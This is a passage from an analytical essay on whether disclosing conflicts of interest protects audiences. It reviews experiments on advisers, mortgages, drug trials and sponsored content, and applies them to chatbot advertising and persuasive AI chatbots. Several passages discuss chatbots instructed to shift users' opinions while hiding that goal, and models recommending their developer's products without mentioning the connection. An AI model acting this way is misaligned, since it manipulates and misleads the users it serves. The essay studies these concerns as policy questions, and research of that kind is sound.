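These experiments test one notice at a time. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue more broadly in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure fails even where each notice is sensible. They say it works only if legislators choose the right facts, companies present them clearly, and the audience reads, understands and uses them.

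Ben-Shahar and Schneider think audiences will usually fail to make good use of disclosures because there are too many of them. A patient or a borrower has limited time and faces a stack of forms, each of which some legislator had a reason to require. Shortening one form helps only a little, since people still have all the others to read. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also doubt that most people want to be equipped to make complicated decisions alone, and think many would rather have good advice.

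By the Wall Street Journal's count, the average annual report that American listed companies file with their regulator grew from roughly 30,000 words in 2000 to 42,000 in 2013. At 250 words a minute, a 42,000-word report takes almost three hours to read. Length can also make a disclosure meaningless. Cain quotes a notice from the broker Charles Schwab that the firm, its employees, its directors and its consultants may hold the securities in question, may have clients who do, and may buy or sell them. This would be true of almost any recommendation, so it gives the reader no reason to doubt one more than another.

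If law or caution leads companies to put an AI label on every edited photograph and automated reply, audiences may overlook the notice that reveals a sponsor.

The other part of the argument is that disclosure displaces stronger rules because it is cheap and easy to agree on. Cain's example is stock analysts whose banks wanted business from the companies they rated. In the early 1990s analysts issued about six "buy" recommendations for every "sell", and by the end of the decade they issued about 50. Less than a month before Enron filed for bankruptcy, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still rated it a "buy" or "strong buy". Some lawsuits and settlements followed, but the main policy response was to require analysts to disclose their conflicts.

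Displacement is hard to prove, since nobody can observe the rule that legislators would have passed instead. In some cases, publicity also seems to have helped bring about stronger rules, as with the car rollover ratings that came before performance standards. The worry is most convincing where an industry offers disclosure as its alternative to a ban.

### Removing the conflict, or adding a better adviser

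Few of these researchers want to abolish disclosure. Loewenstein and colleagues think people deserve accurate information and object mainly to using disclosure instead of removing conflicts of interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore say in *A study of house prices* (2010), a University of Chicago press release, that the benefits of disclosure may outweigh the risks if the audience can interpret it and nobody treats it as a substitute for removing conflicts.

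Removing a conflict of interest means the adviser no longer gains from bad advice. American law, for example, bars doctors from taking kickbacks for referring patients. Removing the conflict protects people who would never have read a notice, and it works against both unconscious and deliberate bias because the money that causes them is gone.

A second adviser may help when the conflict remains. In Study 4 of the 2011 paper, people who got only conflicted advice took it nearly at face value, whether or not they knew about the conflict. People who also heard from an unconflicted adviser put less weight on the conflicted advice. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, though, this worked only under near-perfect conditions, in which the audience knew which adviser had the conflict, the conflicted advice was clearly biased, and both pieces of advice arrived together.

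Robertson likewise found that disclosure improved people's estimates when an unbiased adviser was also available, and that access to such an adviser mattered more than anything else in the experiment. But people were poor judges of when they needed unbiased advice, so a market might not supply enough of it. Some American states therefore require older people to consult an independent adviser before taking out a reverse mortgage, a loan against their home. AI could make second opinions cheaper, since anyone can put the same question to a rival company's model, but they would still need to know that the rival had no stake in the answer.

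### A duty of loyalty for AI assistants

A fiduciary is someone the law obliges to act in another person's best interests, as a lawyer must for a client. The core duty is loyalty, which forbids fiduciaries to benefit themselves at the client's expense without the client's consent. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) proposes holding conversational AI to the same standard. The legal scholar Jack Balkin had earlier argued that companies holding people's data should owe them fiduciary duties. Erickson bases the duty on how a chatbot presents itself, arguing that a company that designs one to seem attentive, knowledgeable and personal invites people to treat it as an adviser and should accept an adviser's responsibilities.

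Under this proposal, a chatbot would not try to prolong a conversation when that harmed the user, and it would sometimes have to tell users that they were mistaken. The company could not sell or exploit users' private information in ways that hurt them. It would also have to disclose or eliminate any conflict of interest, or else the chatbot would decline to answer. In Erickson's example, a platform funded by payday lenders would have to reveal that funding to someone asking about small-business loans. Erickson suggests that a conflict counts if a reasonable person would consider the chatbot compromised.

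One objection is that a chatbot is a tool, like a hammer, and people don't expect loyalty from tools. Erickson replies that hammers don't offer guidance on every part of life in a friendly voice, and that the duty could in any case fall on the companies that design and run the chatbot. Another objection is that a fiduciary chatbot would be paternalistic. Erickson answers that it should behave like a responsible adviser, who would discuss vaping and mention the risks but refuse to help with something seriously illegal. Erickson leaves requests between these extremes to case-by-case judgement, which would be difficult for a company answering millions of questions a day.

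### What the stronger remedies cost

Banning conflicts of interest can leave people with no advice at all, which may be worse than biased advice. Robertson asked one group to value the coin jars without an adviser, and their estimates were wrong by $11.65 on average. People who got heavily biased advice with a notice were wrong by $6.49. The first figure measures error against the true value and the second against the accurate advisers' valuations, but these differ by only about $3 on average, too little to explain the gap between the groups.

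The harm a ban does therefore depends on how much the conflicted adviser knows. Robertson suggests that doctors usually know far more than their patients, so a ban that drove them away would do real damage. Retail stockbrokers may be different, because research has found that hardly anyone picks investments reliably better than chance, and a broker who earns a fee on each trade has a reason to recommend too many trades. Investors might lose little by giving up that advice. Advice from AI models is probably more like a doctor's on some questions and more like a broker's on others.

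A ban can also remove the money that pays for the service. Without ad income, for example, OpenAI might charge people on its Free and Go plans more or offer them less. That would presumably hurt the people least able to pay for a subscription.

Some conflicts would remain under any ban. Robertson cites the surgeon and writer Atul Gawande, who reported that surgeons in McAllen, Texas, increasingly operated on patients with gallstone pain that would probably have gone away, and earned an extra $700 for each operation. Every patient knows that surgeons get paid for surgery, so there was nothing to disclose. Paying surgeons a fixed amount would remove the temptation to operate too often but could tempt them to do too little. Similarly, an AI company that gave up advertising for subscriptions would still want people to keep subscribing and have a stake in what its model recommended about its own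 products.

Fiduciary duties have these problems too. Doctors already owe them, yet drug companies still pay doctors. Loyalty permits some conflicts if the client consents, so the law often ends up requiring disclosure again, and Erickson's own proposal relies on disclosure for many conflicts. The small-business owner who learns that payday lenders fund the chatbot then has to guess, like the students with the coin jars, how much the money has changed the advice.

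A duty of loyalty adds liability for the advice itself, but only if somebody can show that the conflict made the advice worse. That is very hard to show with one surgeon and one patient. But a regulator could ask an AI model the same question thousands of times, with and without a sponsor, and compare the answers. The duty could therefore be easier to enforce against an AI company than against a doctor, as long as the regulator could test the same model, with the same instructions, that the public was using.

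## The case that it depends on what is disclosed

Some researchers think that notices differ too much for a single verdict on disclosure. They think a notice protects people when it tells them something they did not know, the fact bears on their choice, and they can act on it. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window meets all three conditions, because diners can't see the kitchen, they care about food poisoning, and they can usually eat somewhere else. A notice telling ChatGPT users that ChatGPT is an AI fails the first, because they already know.

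The conditional view can account for much of the evidence from both sides. The students with the coin jars learned something new and relevant, but could not tell how much the adviser had added and had nobody else to ask. People put less weight on the conflicted advice when Cain, Loewenstein and Moore gave them a second adviser with no conflict.

Someone who holds that protection depends on what is disclosed could explain any result after the fact by naming whichever condition the notice failed to meet. To be testable, the view needs a theory that predicts in advance which notices will work.

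### How people recognise persuasion

The usual candidate is persuasion knowledge, an idea from consumer research. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, objected that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics. They used the term for a person's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them, and how. People build up this knowledge over a lifetime of dealing with salespeople and advertisements. They combine it with what they know about the particular persuader and the topic, and they rely on it more when they know little about the topic.

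The model's central claim is that recognising a tactic changes what the message means. If an estate agent mentions that another buyer is interested, a first-time buyer may take this as useful news, while someone who knows that agents say it to hurry people along will take it as pressure. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* applies the same idea to a restaurant whose hygiene grade is missing from a review site. A diner without persuasion knowledge may assume the grade is missing because of an oversight or a glitch, but one who has thought about why a restaurant might omit its grade will suspect poor hygiene. Unravelling therefore needs an audience with this kind of knowledge.

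People can use persuasion knowledge only once they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them. So a notice can help when the attempt is hidden, such as when a company pays for its product to appear in a television drama. *This is Advertising!*, a study of such placements, describes two ways a notice might strengthen resistance. It can make people better able to resist by giving them time to prepare counterarguments, and more motivated to resist because people dislike feeling that someone is restricting what they may think.

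These two kinds of resistance affect accuracy differently. Counterarguments work best against weak claims, so they should move people closer to the truth, whereas resentment of pressure makes people resist good and bad claims alike. The model predicts that a well-chosen notice will make people scrutinise a message, but their beliefs may not become more accurate.

### What the model predicts for each kind of notice

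The average effect of a notice depends on how many people learn something from it and how much that changes their reliance on the source. Suppose a chatbot shifts its users' opinions by an average of 10 points on a 100-point scale, and 2% of them think they are talking to a person. Even if disclosing that it is an AI made that 2% immune, the average shift would fall only to 9.8 points. If an automated phone call had the same average effect and 60% of the people who answered took the voice for a human, the same notice could in principle cut the shift to 4 points.

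Disclosing that a speaker is an AI might still not protect audiences, because people may rely on an AI as much as on a person. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite research which found that conversations were about equally persuasive whether people believed their partner was an AI or a human. If that holds widely, disclosing that a caller is an AI would do little to make the call less persuasive, though it would still let people who did not want to talk to a machine hang up.

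An interest disclosure should matter most where the audience does not expect a commercial motive. Boerman, Willemsen and Van Der Aa (2017), in *This Post Is Sponsored*, tested this with Facebook posts from either a celebrity or a brand, with or without the label "Sponsored". The label affected people's use of persuasion knowledge only when the post came from the celebrity. Those who recognised the post as advertising distrusted it more and were less inclined to share it. A brand's own post is obviously advertising, so the label adds little information. By the same reasoning, labelling a separate ad box in ChatGPT probably gives most users little new information, whereas labelling a paid recommendation inside an answer would give them a lot.

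An AI-use label reveals nothing about the maker's aims. It should prompt scrutiny mainly when the audience sees the use of AI as a trick, as with a realistic photograph of a flood that never happened. The model gives no strong reason to expect a label on a news summary or a policy argument to change what people believe.

Intent disclosures should help audiences most, since they reveal both the goal and the tactic, but they can also tell people what they already know. In *Strengthening Children's Advertising Defenses*, Rozendaal, Buijs and van Reijmersdal (2016) showed 159 Dutch children aged 8 to 10 a clip from a television series followed by commercials, including one for Nutella. Before the commercials, a cartoon monster warned some of the children that commercials are meant to make them like and buy the products, and warned others that commercials are not always fair or truthful. Showing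 some children in each warned group a small reminder during the commercials made no difference.

The warning about selling had no measurable effect. Children who had no warning already scored 3.27 out of 4 when asked whether the commercial was there to make them buy Nutella, so there was little room for improvement. The warning about untruths raised children's scepticism towards the commercial from 2.17 to 2.76 on a four-point scale.

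This fits the prediction about what people already know, but it is weaker evidence of protection. Children's desire for Nutella did not differ significantly between the groups. Rozendaal and colleagues report that the second warning reduced desire indirectly, by increasing scepticism, but that inference relies partly on a correlation between the two. The scepticism questions also asked whether the commercial said untrue things, in almost the same words as the warning, so some children may have just repeated what the monster told them.

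One of Cain's experiments fits the model less well. Students followed a suggested figure even after reading that it came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. Perhaps a notice of intent helps only when the message contains reasoning that people can question, which a bare number does not. If so, disclosing intent should work better against a chatbot that argues for something than against one that only quotes a price.

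### Formal and meaningful transparency

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr use this reasoning to separate formal transparency from meaningful transparency. A notice is formally transparent if it satisfies a rule, even if it gives people no information they need. It is meaningfully transparent if it gives them information that they don't already have and that helps them judge what the other side is doing. For a persuasive chatbot, that information is its aim and its instructions.

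One banner in their experiment read, "you are chatting with an AI chatbot," and the other read, "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." Between 98% and 99% of participants knew they had talked to an AI chatbot, including those who saw no notice. The identity notice did not meaningfully change how far the chatbot moved people's opinions, while a notice of its aim and instructions cut the movement roughly in half.

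The EU's AI Act partly accounts for the problem by not requiring a notice that a system is AI when that is already obvious. But the Act requires no other disclosure instead. A company whose campaign chatbot is obviously AI may not have to explain anything to its users, even if it built the chatbot to change their votes.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr trace this gap to the debate the rules came from. Regulators were thinking about pictures and posts on social media, where people want to know whether something is real and who or what produced it. An AI label can provide that information, though Rauchfleisch and Jungherr leave open whether such labels help there. In a conversation, however, people need to know what the other party wants.

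Under the EU regulation on political advertising, whose text is on EUR-Lex, the label on a political ad must name the sponsor, whoever ultimately controls the sponsor, and the election or law the ad concerns. A fuller notice, in the ad or easy to reach from it, must state the sums involved, whether the money was public or private, and whether it came from outside the EU. If the advertiser used personal data to choose its audience, people can also learn which groups it targeted, why, and whether it used AI to target them.

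The regulation is still only a partial model for chatbots, because it does not require sponsors to state what they want people to think. Sponsors seldom need to, since a political party's poster makes its aim clear. A chatbot that discusses housing in a neutral tone does not make its aim clear, so the notice that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose goes beyond the regulation that inspired it.

### Dishonest notices, tired audiences and honest campaigns

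A campaign that hides its purpose in the conversation can also hide it in the notice, and a false notice that looks official might leave people more trusting than no notice would. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore demand binding notices that outsiders can audit.

The political advertising regulation shows in some detail what that would involve. Sponsors must make truthful declarations, and publishers must not run an ad if they cannot get missing or wrong information corrected. Online ads and their notices stay in a public repository for seven years after the ad last appears. Authorities can demand records, normally within eight working days and within 48 hours in the last month before an election. Journalists and approved researchers can request much of the same information. Fines can reach 6% of a sponsor's annual income or worldwide turnover.

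Inspectors with access to a chatbot's instructions could compare them with its notice. But a developer could train a model to favour a position without writing that into any instruction, and only repeated testing would reveal the bias. Fines also have little effect on someone who runs an openly available model from a server abroad. Binding notices would therefore mostly constrain parties, companies and public bodies with something to lose.

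A second worry, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge, is that the effect may weaken as people get used to such notices. Each participant had only one conversation with the chatbot. The effect could weaken because people stop reading the notices, which would leave them unprotected, or because they learn to expect persuasion from campaign chatbots and so need the notices less. A study could tell these apart by giving experienced users a persuasive chatbot without a notice and measuring how much it changed their views.

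There is also some reason to expect intent disclosures to lose their effect more slowly than AI labels. "This is AI" is the same message every time, while an intent disclosure changes with the chatbot's purpose, such as persuading its user to support a particular tax. Lawmakers could require intent disclosures only for chatbots with a persuasive purpose, so that people would see fewer of them.

The objection I find hardest to dismiss concerns campaigns that deserve to persuade.

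A health agency might use a chatbot to tell people accurately why a vaccine is worth having. If the advice is unbiased, any extra discounting that the notice causes is an error, like that of the shopper who undervalues a good kit. Halving the effect on opinion helps people only if their opinion was moving the wrong way. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr call this a tradeoff, since their notice also turned people against the campaign's methods. The damage could spread, since *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* describes an argument that people generalise from one bad experience to beliefs such as "all advertising is untruthful".

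Honest campaigns may suffer less than that experiment suggests. Its notice disclosed the chatbot's goal, its method and its instruction to hide the goal together, so it is unclear how much of the reaction was to the secrecy. A health agency could use a chatbot without that instruction and state its purpose openly. Recognising persuasion also does not always make people suspicious. Across four studies, *Beyond Skepticism* found that drawing on persuasion knowledge can make a source seem more credible. This is plausible when people recognise a tactic as fair, such as citing good evidence. These studies did not test whether the same holds for a chatbot.

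### Where the three positions part

Supporters, critics and those who think it depends on the notice disagree on several points that evidence can settle:

- Do audiences discount advice by about the right amount? The information argument needs them to come close. Critics expect people to discount too little, or by amounts that have little to do with the bias. The conditional view predicts better discounting when a notice reveals the direction and size of the bias, or when people can turn to another source.
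- Does disclosure make advisers more biased or more careful? Supporters expect advisers to give up interests they would be embarrassed to admit, while critics expect moral licensing and strategic exaggeration. The answer may turn on whether advisers can refuse the conflict.
- Is "AI" useful information? The new laws assume that it often is. The persuasion knowledge model predicts that it helps only people who could not already tell, and only if knowing changes how they treat the source.
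- What happens to content without a label? Labels might lead people to believe unlabelled items more, which researchers call the implied-truth effect. An accurate label could then protect people from one item and mislead them about the next.
- Do AI models disclose their interests at all? All three positions assume that somebody gives the notice. A model that recommends its own developer's product writes its own answer and may never mention the connection, in which case the notice would have to come from outside the model.

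## Do people notice and correctly discount a disclosed interest? Evidence from medicine, finance and advertising

Disclosing an interest can improve people's judgement only if they notice the disclosure, understand what it means for the advice, and adjust by roughly the right amount. Researchers have studied each step, using advertisements, mortgages, drug trials and doctors' fees. Many people don't notice the disclosure. Those who do often judge no better than people who were shown none, and in some experiments they judge much worse.

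### Labels that readers look past

Native advertising imitates the articles around it, so readers depend on its label far more than on the label of a separate ad box. The University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* describes two experiments by Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans. In the first, 242 people read a page with two stories, one of them an advertisement that quoted an executive of an invented company. The advertisement had twelve versions, combining four label wordings with three label positions. Only 17 people, or 7%, identified it as advertising.

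Readers were about seven times as likely to recognise the advertisement when it was labelled "advertising" or "sponsored content" as when it was labelled "brand voice" or "presented by". That ratio is very imprecise, because only 17 readers recognised it across all twelve versions.

The second experiment tracked readers' eyes. When the label was at the top of the page, where the Federal Trade Commission had recommended putting it in print, 40% of readers looked at it. The share was 90% for a label in the middle and 60% for one at the bottom. But only 17% of all the readers identified the story as advertising.

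Some of them may have seen the word "sponsored" and misunderstood it. Amazeen and Wojdynski (2017) cite several studies in which many people did not know that it means somebody paid for the content. If so, OpenAI's change from "Sponsored" to "Ad" on its ChatGPT labels was probably an improvement. Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News* describes an experiment in which explicit wording in larger, heavier type significantly raised recognition, so companies that want readers to notice their labels know roughly how to do it.

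Boerman and Van Reijmersdal reviewed 21 studies in *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising* and found that few people noticed the disclosures they were shown. Those who did notice recognised the persuasion attempt, but they also sometimes remembered the brand better, an unintended benefit to the advertiser. Results were mixed on whether disclosure changed people's opinion of the brand or their intention to buy it.

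A later and larger analysis gives a clearer answer on attitudes. In *A meta-analysis of the effects of disclosing sponsored content* (2020), Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues pooled 61 papers that drew on 57 sets of data and found that, on average, disclosure lowered people's opinion of the brand and the credibility they gave the content. Readers who learn of a sponsor therefore tend to adjust their opinions in the direction that discounting requires. The analysis cannot show whether they adjust them by the right amount, because nobody had established the true merits of the brands studied.

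In medicine, patients usually have to look for disclosures themselves, and hardly any of the people who tried the ProPublica website could find their own doctor. Any effect on patients' judgement therefore depends on someone bringing them the information.

### A payment can look like a recommendation

People who notice a disclosed interest may still see it as a reason to trust the adviser. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, point out that a client who hears that a financial adviser has invested in a fund may conclude that the adviser knows the fund well. Patients may take a drug company's consulting fee as a sign that their doctor is an expert. Sah and colleagues also cite research in which many patients accepted that conflicts affect doctors in general, but few could imagine a conflict affecting their own doctor.

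Some evidence from patients fits this. Managed Care's *Physician disclosure strengthens patients’ trust* reports on a study of letters telling patients of two large physician groups, in Boston and Los Angeles, how the groups paid their primary care doctors. Earlier payment schemes, such as a fixed sum per patient, had caused a backlash because they might keep doctors from recommending expensive but necessary care. Patients who got a letter felt more competent to judge, and the magazine presented the study as evidence that disclosure builds trust. Patients who trust a doctor more after learning about an incentive to withhold care have either concluded, perhaps correctly, that the incentive is weak, or mistaken candour for reliability.

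Audiences distinguish between kinds of interest. In *Effects of different sponsorship disclosure message types* (2020), readers of online product reviews found a reviewer who disclosed a free product as acceptable as one who disclosed nothing. They trusted the reviewer less if the disclosure mentioned payment or a sales commission, and a commission also lowered their opinion of the brand. The distinction is reasonable, because a commission rises with every sale, while the reviewer keeps a free product whether or not readers buy. But readers' tolerance of free products gives companies a reason to give reviewers products instead of money.

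### The mortgage experiment

The clearest evidence that people can notice and read a disclosure but misunderstand it comes from American mortgages. A mortgage broker arranges loans that a lender then buys. The lender pays $100,000 for a $100,000 loan at its standard rate, but pays a premium if the borrower has agreed to a higher rate, because the loan is worth more. According to *Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures* (2004), a Federal Trade Commission staff report, an extra quarter of a percentage point was worth about $1,000 on a loan of that size, and three quarters of a point about $2,500.

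A broker can keep the premium or pass it on to the borrower by charging lower fees up front, which suits people who are short of cash or expect to move soon. The US housing department thought many borrowers wrongly believed brokers were shopping on their behalf, and in 2002 it proposed that brokers disclose the premium. Lenders who dealt with borrowers directly earned the same extra money from a high rate but would not have to disclose it.

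Under the proposal, a broker's form might show a $4,000 charge, a $2,500 payment from the lender, and the $1,500 the borrower owed. A direct lender offering the same loan would show only $1,500.

Lacko and Pappalardo (2004), in *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition*, tested this on about 500 people who had recently taken out a mortgage. They randomly assigned them to five groups of 103 or 104. Everyone saw the costs of two hypothetical loans and said which was cheaper and which they would choose. Three groups each saw a different version of a form that disclosed the premium on the broker's loan, and two control groups saw forms without the disclosure. The forms did not say which loan came from a broker.

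| | No disclosure (two groups) | Premium disclosed (three groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Broker's loan cheaper: identified it as cheaper | about 90% | 63% to 72% |
| Broker's loan cheaper: chose it | 85% and 94% | 60% to 70% |
| Broker's loan cheaper: chose the dearer loan | 0% and 3% | 16% to 27% |
| Loans cost the same: recognised this | 95% and 99% | 49% to 57% |

When the loans cost the same, most of the people who made a mistake thought the direct lender's loan was cheaper. The notice had drawn their attention to the broker's earnings, which they confused with their own costs. Moving the notice to a second page did not end the confusion. The loan figures were accurate, so b and the correct discount were both zero, and the discount that disclosure caused increased the remaining error |b − d|.

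The experiment's design limits what it can show about the policy. The broker's loan was always cheaper than the other or equal to it, so prejudice against brokers could only appear as a mistake. If brokers had charged more, as the housing department feared they often did, the same prejudice would sometimes have led people to the better loan. Participants also couldn't haggle, which was one of the benefits the department hoped for. Lacko and Pappalardo used simplified forms so that people would see the notice, and they say their results apply only to borrowers who notice and read it.

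Even so, the control groups give a strong reason to disclose the loan's cost rather than the broker's pay. About nine in ten people in those groups found the cheaper loan from the cost figures alone, without knowing what the broker earned. In *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, Lacko and Pappalardo (2007) went on to test redesigned forms with more than 800 mortgage customers, and the FTC reported that clearer cost disclosures significantly improved customers' understanding of what a loan would cost. Borrowers need to know the price of the loan, and the broker's income is a poor clue to whether that price is too high when the form already states the price.

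This argument applies only partly to advice on other subjects, because people can compare the prices of mortgages, but a patient deciding whether to take a drug cannot look up how much it will help them.

### Doctors judging drug trials

Doctors are better placed than patients to judge how much a sponsor's money matters, because they can read the study. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* describes a 2012 experiment in which Aaron Kesselheim and eight colleagues sent 269 American specialists in internal medicine summaries of trials of three invented drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. The trials were of high, medium or low rigour. The summaries named the funder as a large drug company or the National Institutes of Health, the main American public funder of medical research, or did not mention funding. Each doctor read three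 summaries, together covering all three levels of rigour and all three versions of the funding information.

The doctors recognised which trials were more rigorous. When trials were equally rigorous, they found the industry-funded results less credible and were less willing to act on them.

The Incidental Economist considers whether this was rational. Drug companies have withheld data, left unfavourable trials unpublished and paid ghostwriters, and none of this would be visible in a summary. A doctor who knows this history has reason to trust industry trials less, even when the described methods are excellent. But these cases do not show how much more common such problems are in industry research than elsewhere, so nobody can say whether the doctors discounted the trials too much or too little. If they discounted them too much, patients could miss out on a drug that works.

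Doctors do not always discount a disclosed interest. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes in the interpretation*, a randomised trial among Dutch psychiatrists, found that disclosing industry funding made no difference to how reliable or relevant they judged a trial of an invented antipsychotic. Positive results made them more critical. Psychiatrists who saw drug company representatives or received money from a company found the trial more credible, which suggests that readers' own interests can weaken the effect of someone else's disclosure. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a three-arm randomised trial among general practitioners, found no evidence that these disclosures had a large effect on confidence in a study's conclusions.

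One explanation is that some experiments draw more attention to the funding than others. A doctor who reads three summaries in a row, each with a different funder, can guess that the researchers are interested in the funder, and knows that suspicion of drug companies is the respectable answer. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review*, make this criticism of the earlier research and cite a study that showed each doctor only one summary and found no effect. They then ran a trial in which the judgements had consequences.

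### Peer reviewers who believed they could correct for bias

The trial ran at the Annals of Emergency Medicine, a leading journal in its field, from 2014 to 2018. The journal normally hid authors' names and conflicts of interest from its peer reviewers, the experts who assess manuscripts before it decides whether to publish them. In the trial, software sent roughly half of the reviewers the authors' full conflict-of-interest statement within a day of the manuscript. It alternated between reviewers of the same paper, so John and colleagues could compare informed and uninformed ratings of identical work. They obtained 3,041 reviews from 838 people, and their main comparison covered 888 manuscripts.

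Reviewers who saw the statements rated the manuscripts 2.74 out of 5 on average, and those who did not rated them 2.70. For papers whose authors had declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85, so seeing the statement was, if anything, associated with a slightly higher rating. The 95% confidence interval for that difference ran from 0.05 points lower to 0.26 points higher. Editors at the journal had earlier said they would need a difference of about 0.4 points to change their decision on a paper, so the data rule out a drop that large.

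In a later survey, 78% of the reviewers who had received a statement remembered seeing it. Reviewers were more likely to agree that the authors had significant conflicts when the authors had declared some. They said that conflicts were important and strongly believed that they could correct for them. Yet when John and colleagues asked reviewers how they would have scored the paper with the opposite information, the reviewers gave almost the same scores. And 81% said the statement had not affected their written comments at all.

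Reviewers may have had little to correct for. Of the 525 manuscripts with declared conflicts, only 115 reported commercial funding, while 140 reported government money and 118 money from non-profit organisations. It is sensible for a reviewer not to mark a manuscript down for a government grant. But ratings of the commercially funded manuscripts were also nearly identical, at 2.88 with the notice and 2.85 without. That comparison was small and could have missed a drop of up to about a quarter of a point.

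Another possibility is that reviewers had already detected the bias in the manuscript itself. John and colleagues reply that reviewers who saw no statement should then have rated conflicted papers lower than the rest, but they rated them higher. Well-funded research may be better in other ways, though, so the higher ratings do not rule out that reviewers had marked these papers down for bias. Large adjustments in opposite directions did not cancel out in the average either, because ratings of conflicted papers varied by about the same amount with and without the statement.

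The most likely problem is that nobody had told the reviewers what to do. A reviewer who learns that a drug company paid for a trial could recommend rejection, check the methods more closely or consult a statistician, but the profession has not agreed on which of these is right. Reviewers who already check the methods of every paper may reasonably have felt they had nothing to add.

### Patients who learned about their own doctors

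In *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021) studied 1,903 patients with appointments at a large American academic hospital in 2015 and 2016. Their appointments were all with doctors who had earned more than $20,000 from industry in the previous year. Randomly selected patients received appointment reminder letters that disclosed their doctor's industry ties. Some of these letters also explained the risks of such ties, the benefits, or both.

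Patients who received the disclosure missed or cancelled appointments no more often than the others. Of the 1,276 patients who attended, 867 answered a survey afterwards. The disclosure clearly improved recipients' knowledge of the doctor's financial relationships, but their trust in the doctor and the hospital did not differ significantly from the other patients'. Spelling out the risks or the benefits made no significant difference to any outcome.

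The trial would often have missed differences between groups smaller than 0.3 points on the trust scale. Veeva's *Physician disclosures in the real world of conflicting interests*, a record of the trial's plan, reports that 850 patients in five groups gave the researchers an 82% chance of detecting a difference of that size between two groups. A 0.3-point difference is a Cohen's d of about 0.43, close to a medium effect.

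Unchanged trust also doesn't clearly show that patients failed to discount their doctors' advice. Some patients had presumably known their doctors for years and may have had good evidence that the advice was sound. The hospital might even have been right to expect some of its best specialists to be among the doctors with the largest consulting fees. To judge whether patients discounted well, researchers would need to know which recommendations the money had distorted and whether informed patients were quicker to question those. Attendance and trust don't measure this. The trial does show that a letter can inform people without frightening them away from their doctors. That eases one worry about disclosure in medicine, but it gives little support to the hope that patients will use the information to protect themselves.

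### When a warning feels like a request

People in all of the studies above received the notice on paper or on a screen. In a consulting room or a bank, the adviser often discloses the interest in person and waits for an answer. Such disclosures made people follow advice that they trusted less in the six experiments in *The Burden of Disclosure*.

In the first experiment, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain recruited 240 members of the public to a research truck in Pittsburgh. Half acted as advisers and half as choosers. Each chooser picked one of two lotteries, with the prize decided by the roll of a die. Lottery A was plainly better, with a top prize of a $20 voucher, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. The adviser wrote down a recommendation, handed it over with the list of prizes, and watched the chooser decide. Advisers with a conflict of interest got a lottery roll of their own only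 if the chooser picked lottery B.

When the adviser had no conflict of interest, 93% of choosers picked A, the better option. When the adviser had an undisclosed conflict, 42% picked B, the inferior one. When the adviser had to disclose the conflict by copying out a sentence by hand, 76% picked B.

Advisers with a disclosed conflict recommended B somewhat more often, but this does not explain the difference. Among choosers whose adviser had recommended B, 53% followed the advice when the conflict was hidden and 81% when it was disclosed. Yet disclosure lowered their trust, measured as agreement that the adviser had put their interests first, from 3.35 to 2.86 on a five-point scale. They also felt more uncomfortable about turning the adviser down, felt more pressure to help, and were less pleased with their choice.

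Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, after the feeling of meeting a beggar one would have crossed the street to avoid. Before the disclosure, a chooser who rejects the advice is only disagreeing about lotteries. Afterwards, both people know that the adviser will lose a prize if the chooser says no, so the disclosure, which the law intends as a warning, becomes a request for a favour.

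The other five experiments varied the stakes, the source of the notice and the chooser's privacy:

| Experiment | Pairs with a conflict | Share of choosers who picked the inferior lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic version | 93 | Hidden 42%; disclosed 76% |
| 2. Prizes worth about 2.5 times as much | 62 | Hidden 30%; disclosed 75% |
| 3. Source of the notice | 72 | From the adviser 75%; from the experimenters 53% |
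| 4. Whether the adviser knows about the notice | 126 | From the adviser 77%; from the experimenters, adviser aware 60%; from the experimenters, adviser unaware 43% |
| 5. Choice made alone | 71 | Hidden 12%; disclosed 42% |
| 5. Choice made in front of the adviser, then a chance to change it | 68 | Hidden 21%; disclosed 71% at first and 41% after the second chance |
| 6. Adviser knows something the chooser does not | 66 | Hidden 55%; disclosed 82% |

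In the second experiment, better prizes made choosers less willing to follow bad advice when the adviser's interest was undisclosed, but hardly affected those who had heard the disclosure. This is evidence against the idea that people gave in only because the prizes were trivial.

Experiments 3 and 4 separate the information in a notice from the social pressure it creates. Every chooser learned of the conflict, and trust was about the same whether the notice came from the adviser or the experimenters. But choosers followed bad advice less often when the notice came from the experimenters, and less often still when it added that the adviser did not know they had seen it. The drop in trust therefore can't explain why the groups chose differently. In the statistical analysis, pressure to comply accounted for much of the difference between the effects of the adviser's notice and the experimenters'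 notice.

In the fifth experiment, some choosers decided after the adviser had left. Others decided in front of the adviser and could then reconsider. Of the choosers who had heard a disclosure and initially followed bad advice, 43% changed their minds once they were alone, compared with none of those who had heard no disclosure.

In Experiment 6, the adviser had some expertise, because one prize in each lottery was a "mystery gift" that only the adviser could identify. A recommendation of B might therefore have been good advice. Disclosure still raised the share of people who picked B, but the statistical evidence that they did so because of pressure was weaker than before.

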